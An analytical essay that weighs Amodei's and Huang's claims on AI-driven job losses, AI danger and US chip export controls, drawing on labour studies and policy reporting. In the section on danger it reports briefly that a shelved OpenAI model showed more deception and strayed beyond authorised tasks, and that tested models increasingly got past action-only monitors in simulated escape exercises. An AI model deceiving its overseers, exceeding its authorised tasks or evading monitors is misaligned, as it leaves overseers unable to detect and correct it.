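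His position in September is also hard to reconcile with the one he took in Paris. If each company decides for itself whether its model is safe, the public has to trust a developer that works in a dark room and says the model is safe. Open-weight developers would let outsiders examine their models, but Huang did not ask closed developers to do the same. With Amodei's evaluators, at least some outsiders could see what closed developers are doing.

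Other critics of Amodei had a better objection than Huang's. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Cohere, a smaller AI developer, objected to the leading companies setting joint standards, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026).

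These critics have a point, because an agreement to limit progress tends to preserve the companies' ranking when they sign it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could answer that the leading company also gives up the most, since it would otherwise pull further ahead. Either way, the remedy is for public officials to set the limits and check that companies follow them, which is the kind of regulation Huang rejects.

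The two men met again on 29 September at a White House lunch for technology executives, where Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Stan (2026) says in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that The Next Web had not verified it. The account doesn't include Huang's questions. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, which Huang had helped to promote, so he was at least willing to support voluntary promises.

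Amodei wanted legislation as well as promises, and in November he published a set of principles for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers withhold it after a warning sign, either by choice or because the rules compel them. Huang would let developers decide whether to withhold a model.

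## What has the evidence shown about job losses and AI danger?

Amodei made his jobs forecast on 28 May 2025 and gave a range of one to five years, so the forecast period ends in May 2030. In a US labour force of roughly 170 million, his lower unemployment figure, 10%, would mean about 10 million more people out of work than at the current rate of 4%. His higher figure, 20%, would mean about 27 million more.

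Huang's view is harder to test because he gave no date or numbers. He accepted that some jobs would disappear but expected more productive companies to hire more people. His entries in this table are partly inferred from that argument.

| | If Amodei is right, by May 2030 | If Huang is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10% to 20% | No lasting rise |
| Entry-level office jobs | About half gone | Some gone, with new jobs replacing them |
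| Total employment | Lower by roughly 10 to 27 million | Higher |
| Companies that use AI heavily | Fewer staff, especially beginners | More staff |

Both men could be partly right. Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while other kinds of work grow fast enough to keep unemployment low.

### Unemployment at 4%

Amodei's earliest date, May 2026, passed without anything like 10% unemployment. The rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026).

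Unemployment fell despite the job losses because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work. About 178,000 people left the labour force in November, and the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Some of those people may have given up looking because of AI. But even if all one million had kept looking and failed to find work, unemployment would be only about 4.6%.

Low immigration is a simpler explanation for much of the weak job growth. The economist Dean Baker points out in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the last three months. By most estimates, that is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. The economist Carl Weinberg told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and running out of people to hire. If so, employers should be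 bidding up wages, but hourly pay rose only 3% in a year when prices rose 3.7%.

Amodei's forecast could still come true. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years, and it rose by about five in less than two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007. But it took the worst recession in decades to cause that rise, and nothing in the current figures resembles a recession.

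### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence for Amodei's view concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

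They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. In their main measure, a task counts fully if GPT-4 alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would need extra software to do so. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

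The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That is below the 50% Amodei forecast, and his figure was for jobs lost, whereas part of this gap comes from growth elsewhere. Amodei also expected employers to replace staff suddenly once AI was good enough, so a straight-line projection is a poor match for his forecast.

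Graduates seem to be affected too. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Orr and colleagues scored each subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates took before language models became common, so later changes in career choice could not affect the score.

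Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, by contrast, found little change in base pay. The two results are compatible. The payroll study compares pay within the same kind of job, while part of the fall in graduates' earnings came from people moving into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop lowers the figure for graduates' earnings without affecting programmers' pay.

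### Why the job mix has hardly changed

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found almost no effect of AI on the workforce as a whole. Its researchers measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and summarised the results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The mix changed slightly faster than it did in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

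In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. The Yale researchers acknowledged that their method could miss small disruptions but would detect a widespread one. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms they followed rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

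A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the advocacy group RAISE US suggests that the problem may extend beyond the young. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are failing to hire rather than laying people off. They also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, so AI may account for only part of the 1.5 million.

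Amodei forecast both the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10%, but the same figures show that the first could not by itself cause the second. The report counts about 32 million white-collar jobs, and only some are entry-level. Adding 10 million people to the unemployed would require the loss of nearly a third of all white-collar jobs, with nobody finding other work. A wider definition of white-collar work would lower that fraction, but experienced workers would still have to lose their jobs in large numbers, and so far they haven't.

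### Is AI the cause?

Rising interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation for the job losses. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for sensitivity to rates, the estimated fall in employment for the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, stayed at 18 percentage points. The adjustment is based on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, and office jobs may have reacted differently in 2022.

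Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a less clear-cut answer in government records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Education makes a much bigger difference. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so a general slump in demand for graduates would look a lot like an effect of AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the Stanford estimate from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, the estimate falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because language models are best at knowledge people learn from books and lectures. The researchers therefore treat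 the unadjusted and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when the model could do few jobs well and most companies had barely tried it. Employers may have held back because of what they expected AI to do, but some of the drop probably had other causes. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and lost ground from mid-2020. By late 2022 they were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019 compared with other young workers. Since then they have lost about 17 more points, which the end of a temporary boom can't easily explain.

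Similar losses in earlier downturns are a further reason for caution about attributing recent ones to AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared young and older workers in exposed industries and in others, both recently and in earlier downturns. The relative employment of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 16% in the recent period. It fell by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the one that began in 2007, both of which came before large language models.

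In both earlier periods, exposed industries also cut older workers, as companies usually do when business is bad. This time, employment of older workers in those industries seems to have risen slightly, though the estimate is imprecise, and there has been no recession. AI replacing beginners would produce this pattern, but so would cautious employers keeping their staff and stopping recruitment. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data.

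### Why the estimates differ so much

ADP's customers are larger than the average employer and have more people in occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13% in the ADP sample but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey, and the survey figure's margin of error includes zero. Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 12% in another national survey when they added up all the workers, but only 2% when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

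Surveys reach few people of a given age in a given occupation, so their estimates are noisy. Tucker's records cover far more workers, and his 12% is closer to the payroll figure. But he classified workers by industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed and a programmer at a supermarket chain doesn't.

Exposure can mean either what AI could do or what people use it for. The Yale researchers compared exposure scores with records of how people used Claude and found little correlation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors got similar results with each of five other exposure scores, so their finding probably doesn't depend on the choice of score.

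Studies of unemployment tend to find smaller effects from AI than studies of employment do, largely because employers have cut hiring more than existing staff. Unemployment figures count a laid-off worker who is looking for another job, but not a graduate who gets no offers and goes back to university. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, attributes most of the employment decline to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, and finds only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

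*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August 2026, since graduates' unemployment peaks in summer. To include these missing graduates, it also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. But the 2026 rate was not significantly higher than in the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. This is the best recent evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, though it is weaker evidence against a slow decline, which might be too small to detect from one summer to the next. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points, and thinks AI may be partly responsible.

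California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from workers exposed to AI up to May 2026, but claims rose among those with a college education. California has an unusually large number of technology companies, so the increase may be an early sign of wider job losses or may only reflect local conditions.

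Hiring is also weak across the economy, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. When companies do little hiring or firing, people with jobs tend to keep them and newcomers struggle to find work, with or without AI. But general weakness doesn't fully explain why hiring has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI.

Anthropic's own economists reached a similar conclusion to the outside researchers. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, and only "suggestive evidence" that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. These findings don't support Amodei's forecast, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them.

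AI is probably one reason why beginners are finding it harder to get office jobs, but nobody has reliably measured how much of the difficulty it causes. Huang was wrong if he meant that AI isn't making it harder for any group to find work. So far he has been closer to the truth about overall employment.

### Does productivity create jobs?

More productive companies will hire more people, as Huang expects, only if their sales grow faster than their output per employee. If AI lets each employee do 25% more work, a company whose sales grow by 40% needs 12% more staff, while one whose sales grow by 10% needs 12% fewer. The result depends on how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper or better.

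Radiology is a popular example on Huang's side. Software can read many medical scans very well, and according to the Brookings article it can already outperform doctors, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. Cheaper scan reading may lead doctors to order more scans, which would be Huang's mechanism at work. But the article's explanation is that rules, liability and privacy concerns have slowed the use of AI in medicine. Radiologists may be busy because hospitals have not yet automated much of their work. They are also highly trained specialists, so their success is weak evidence about what will happen to entry-level workers.

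Economists have described AI both reducing the number of people needed for their own work and increasing demand for them. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council had roughly 35 staff to do, though he was not proposing cuts. Casey Mulligan, who also worked at the council, said AI tools he built in two government offices had increased the demand for economists. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm asked where senior people would come from if the junior posts disappeared, according to EconoTimes. A shortage of senior staff would take years to appear in employment figures.

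The payroll study tests this more systematically, using Anthropic's records of whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 10% for each standard deviation on the automation scale. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mostly ask for help, and for workers in their forties it rose by about 2% per standard deviation. The results therefore fit Huang's account in some occupations and Amodei's in others.

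This evidence is limited because it comes from one company's customers and Claude itself sorted it. It also gives Huang limited reassurance about the future. About half of ordinary chatbot use was helping people, according to the Brookings article, but 77% of the tasks businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were automation. If companies move from giving employees a chatbot to building AI into their operations, the balance will shift towards replacing workers.

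Both forecasts require a large rise in productivity, because output per worker would go up whether companies produced the same output with half the beginners or grew because AI had made them more efficient. The evidence for such a rise is still thin. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records. Workers said chatbots made them more productive, and employers reorganised tasks, but two years after ChatGPT's release any effect on earnings or hours was no larger than 2%. The models of 2024 were much less capable than today's. Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November that the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States were "debatable and not large".

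Huge investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, according to Rainey. Nvidia's chips are central to that investment, so Huang can fairly cite it. But these jobs are in building the machines and could disappear when construction slows, whereas Huang promised growth at the companies that use the machines.

### Cyberattacks, biology and a shelved model

Most of Amodei's warnings about danger have no date. The main exception is his September 2026 warning that a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. Huang sees safety as an engineering problem that good testing can manage.

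Criminals have already made more use of AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This supports Amodei's view that wide access helps attackers. But the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is closer to Huang's view that engineers can manage the problem.

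In biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have the greatest advantage, the best experiment found no clear danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Those who had help from AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks. The models apparently didn't close the gap between knowing how to do laboratory work and having the skill to do it. However, the result applies to beginners using models from mid-2025, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who need less help and could do more with it.

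OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, gave some support to the warnings about losing control of AI. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

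Amodei could cite this as proof that a leading developer still can't reliably train a model to behave. Huang could cite it as proof that his approach works, since OpenAI tested the model, found the fault and held it back though no law required it to. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But one good decision doesn't show that every developer would make the same one, and the public might not hear about a model that failed a test and went on sale anyway. A developer can also still use a model internally after withholding it from customers. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies believe their employers' strongest internal models can't be released safely.

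None of these events directly measures how likely a catastrophe is. If one person puts the chance at 5% a year and another at 0.1%, both expect a typical year to pass without one, so a quiet year barely helps to decide between them. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the more worried person a 49% chance of being right after a year without a catastrophe. Huang therefore can't refute Amodei by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened. For the same reason, Amodei can't prove his case with ordinary cybercrime, which would probably have increased even if AI could never escape human control.

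Trends in testing are more informative, because the two men expect different trends. If safety is an engineering problem that developers are solving, bad behaviour should become easier to detect as their methods improve. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported the opposite in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, one of the main things overseers check. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. The models were following instructions, so the tests measured what they can do, not what they would do uninstructed. But Huang's confidence in testing depends on tests catching models that misbehave, and they are becoming less reliable at that.

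## Which company got its way in Washington?

Officials had to decide which chips Nvidia could sell before there was agreement on how dangerous AI is. Nvidia won most of those decisions between May 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic has done better since, although the bills closest to its position had not become law by early December 2026.

| Date | Decision | Closer to the wishes of |
|---|---|---|
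| April 2025 | The administration restricts the H20 | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | The administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales for a 25% payment | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Nvidia, with conditions |
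| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need a licence for Blackwells | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Anthropic |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the defence bill | Mostly Anthropic |

### The H20 and the Diffusion Rule

The Trump administration restricted the H20 a month after Anthropic had asked it to. That is weak evidence that Anthropic persuaded anyone, since its request was one of many answers to a public consultation. The decision is stronger evidence that Huang's influence was limited at the time. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that he personally lobbied Trump to loosen the restrictions on China. He had started by early April 2025, but the administration restricted the H20 anyway.

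Nvidia got what it wanted in May, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Nvidia had asked for significant changes to the rule, while Anthropic had asked the government to keep and tighten it. But the administration had its own reasons to drop a rule that its predecessor had published five days before leaving office. Even David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who supports almost every other control on China, told senators that there were "some good reasons" for the decision.

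The decision may have given Nvidia more than it had publicly asked for. Since October 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. According to Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, the Biden administration made that requirement part of the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule without writing a replacement. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia could then apparently buy the Blackwells that its parent still couldn't. BIS didn't address this until 31 May 2026, when it said that such sales needed a licence. Feith inferred from that statement that chips could have been sold this way without one, and asked the senators to find out how many had been.

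In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales to China. Its AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. Anthropic praised most of the plan but quoted that passage in objecting to the H20 decision. It argued that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. A chip has to read a model's weights again for each new piece of text it generates, so memory bandwidth can matter more than how fast the chip does arithmetic. The administration continued to allow the sales.

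### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Nvidia then stopped the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill in late 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing, and Congress left it out, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia takes in that much about every six minutes at its latest rate of revenue. Its rivals could also afford lobbyists, so the White House's support probably helped Nvidia more than its spending did.

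Anthropic, by contrast, was pushing to keep chips like the H200 out of China, and Chhabra asked a Senate subcommittee to do so on 2 December 2025. Two days later the subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Pete Ricketts, and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed the SAFE Chips Act, which would have frozen the existing limits for 30 months. This sequence comes from *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese-language article hostile to Anthropic. Senators from two parties rarely write a bill in two days, so Ricketts and Coons had probably agreed on most of it before Chhabra spoke.

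Trump still announced that month that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News reports that he called the payment a tariff, though a tariff is normally a tax on imports. The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, since $10 billion of them would bring in $2.5 billion.

The BIS rule of January 2026 put the announcement into practice by allowing case-by-case review of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to conditions on security and supply. Feith calls the licensing terms relatively restrictive and says that no H200s had reached China by April. He thinks Chinese resistance may explain this as much as American caution. Some officials in Beijing may have wanted to push developers towards Huawei, and some buyers may have been holding out for Blackwells or getting better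 chips by other routes.

Nvidia won the argument over the H200, but sales of the chip stayed small and Nvidia stopped shipping it in November. In its latest quarter, the company still made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips, according to Faisal, which is about 2% of its revenue.

### Three bills on chips

The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act tried again in February 2026, when Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate. Warren described it as a reworking of the earlier bill, according to Sleepy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act with bipartisan support. By mid-July senators were preparing to put all three into their draft of the next defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office.

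The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. Trump's policy already kept Blackwells out of China, so the bill would mainly stop him from reversing that policy. If it becomes law around the end of 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, during the period that Anthropic considers decisive.

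The bill doesn't ban the H200, the chip whose sale Amodei called "crazy". BIS could keep licensing it case by case, and Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. Congress has had a similar window for large arms sales for decades. In 2019 it voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. If the procedure for chips works the same way, a president could still approve H200 sales over Congress's objections.

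Senator Dave McCormick also backed language in the bill against remote access. BIS has since issued its own rule on remote access, but a later administration could withdraw it much more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists three methods the draft allowed: inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and signals that a chip must respond to.

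The signals would be the hardest of these to fake. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because a poor connection can also cause one. A written assurance depends on the honesty of the company that signs it. Inspections can fail too, if prosecutors are right that the conspirators in the Supermicro case showed inspectors replicas.

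The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But the Democratic congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia now requires cloud companies abroad to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which supports what Foster said.

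The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls on these, and Nvidia doesn't sell them. The bill would restrict the equipment that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell and service in China, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Servicing matters because the machines soon become less useful without spare parts and specialist repairs. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed it to require American permission instead. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year, so it may have more at stake in this bill than Nvidia has in the other two.

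According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the two companies were still asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in late September. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's campaign against his earlier bill and added, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang had little to lose by changing his position, because Nvidia can't sell Blackwells to China anyway and has told investors not to expect any revenue from the country.

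Shortly before that hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add all three bills to the defence package. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Scott had not signalled support for the bills before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both houses still have to pass the package, and then Trump has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and it overrode Trump's veto of the bill for 2021.

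### Huang's resignation and the rule on remote access

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Trump personally invited him to return, according to *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (Olson, 2026), and the board reinstated him later that month.

On 16 November, four days after the resignation, BIS announced a rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls on advanced chips. Anthropic had asked for limits on remote access in April 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have imposed some, and the administration had put nothing in their place for 18 months. NPR says the administration had resisted adding such rules until the scandal. BIS is unlikely to have written the rule in four days, so officials had probably prepared much of it already, and the scandal made it easier to publish.

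The administration tightened the rules only after the public learned of the affair, though Trump had known about it for much longer. Intelligence officials first briefed him in October 2025, according to a New York Times report that NPR cites, and he allowed H200 sales two months later. In May 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told colleagues in a memo that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) reports that he made the accusation more forcefully than the CIA had. The memo had little effect, according to Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), which adds that intelligence agencies are still unsure whether she was a spy.

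The scandal also helped the three bills, but they already had support and were on their way into the Senate's defence bill in July, months before the first news stories. Scott gave his approval on the day of a televised hearing about Nvidia's compliance, when refusing would have been awkward.

Congress is still looking into Nvidia. The day after the two House committees questioned Huang, they questioned the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. ABC News reports that lawmakers found differences between the two men's accounts. Scott told Nvidia to preserve its records, and Lutnick is due to testify to Scott's committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Democratic congresswoman Yvette Clarke expects them to investigate what Trump knew.

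These inquiries could affect exports even without a new law. Lutnick's department issues the licences, and officials who may have to defend an approval under oath have a reason to deny the application. Trump is applying the opposite pressure. During Huang's testimony, he posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if investigators found nothing important.

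Some technology executives and investors have suggested that Anthropic engineered Huang's fall and that its co-founder Jack Clark was behind the press reports. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, shared a post that accused Clark by name. David Sacks also raised suspicions of a coordinated effort and said that safety advocates aligned with Anthropic stood to benefit. Dellinger (2026) examined the theory in a Gizmodo article, *Sam Altman (Who Knows a Thing or Two About Getting Fired) Won't*, and found that the evidence was mostly Clark's earlier professional contact with one of the New York Times reporters. One would expect a policy chief at a large AI company to know reporters who cover AI. Dellinger adds that national security officials inside the administration were already trying to curb Huang's influence, so the theory isn't needed to explain who wanted him gone.

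### How much did the companies' influence matter?

Huang's access to Trump is unusual for any executive. Olson describes him putting the president on speakerphone at a conference and adopting the word "superintelligence" as soon as Trump said he preferred it to "AI". His access explains the H20 reversal better than it explains any other chip decision. The administration dropped its own restriction within three months, although the chip had not changed and China still had nothing with comparable memory.

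But Trump also wanted better relations with China, which gave him another reason to relax the controls. In October 2025 he discussed Chinese purchases of American chips with President Xi Jinping at a summit in South Korea, and the H200 decision followed in December. In 2025 the administration also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Feith says it did so after Beijing threatened to retaliate. If Trump was willing to give up that rule for diplomacy, he might have allowed some chip sales without encouragement from Huang.

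The defeat of the GAIN AI Act is the best-documented case of Nvidia's influence, since the company lobbied against the bill and Congress dropped it. But the White House also opposed the bill, perhaps with Nvidia's encouragement, so nobody can tell how much of the outcome was due to Nvidia's lobbying.

Anthropic had no comparable access to the president. The Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump called its leaders "leftwing nut jobs". The administration is unlikely to have restricted remote access as a favour to Anthropic.

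Anthropic had more allies in Congress, and it spent money on politics. Sleepy reports that in 2026 the company made two donations of $20 million each to a non-profit run by Public First, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, and that Amodei gave $1 million to the group's political action committee. A Republican branch of Public First spent more than $260,000 on Ricketts's re-election. On 10 February Amodei met Republican members of the Banking Committee and, separately, Warren. Warren and Banks then announced the AI Overwatch Act, and Anthropic made its first $20 million donation two days after the meetings.

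The politicians had already taken their positions, though the dates look suspicious when listed together. Ricketts proposed his bill in December 2025, before the election-year spending. Banks had already fought for the GAIN AI Act, and Warren was reworking that bill rather than taking up a new cause. The donations may have helped keep supporters of export controls in office, and Amodei's meetings may have affected details of the bill, but neither explains why the senators supported controls in the first place.

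Sleepy makes the broader accusation that a faction centred on Anthropic has been behind nearly every restriction on Nvidia for five years. The personal connections are real. Chhabra and Jason Matheny both worked at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, and joined the Biden White House in 2021. CSET received almost $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Matheny later became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and Chhabra now runs the company's national security policy.

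But most of this happened too early for Anthropic to have directed it. In March 2021, two months before Anthropic announced its first large funding round, a national commission on AI recommended keeping China two generations behind in chips. The first controls on AI chips came in October 2022, before the company had released Claude. Anthropic later hired people who had helped build the policy. That gave it expertise and contacts, and may help explain why its proposals so often match what supporters of export controls in Congress already want.

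Those allies still haven't granted Anthropic's most urgent request. In December 2025, Chhabra asked for an end to H200 sales, but a year later Washington would still consider an application to sell the chip.

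## How far do commercial interests explain the two positions?

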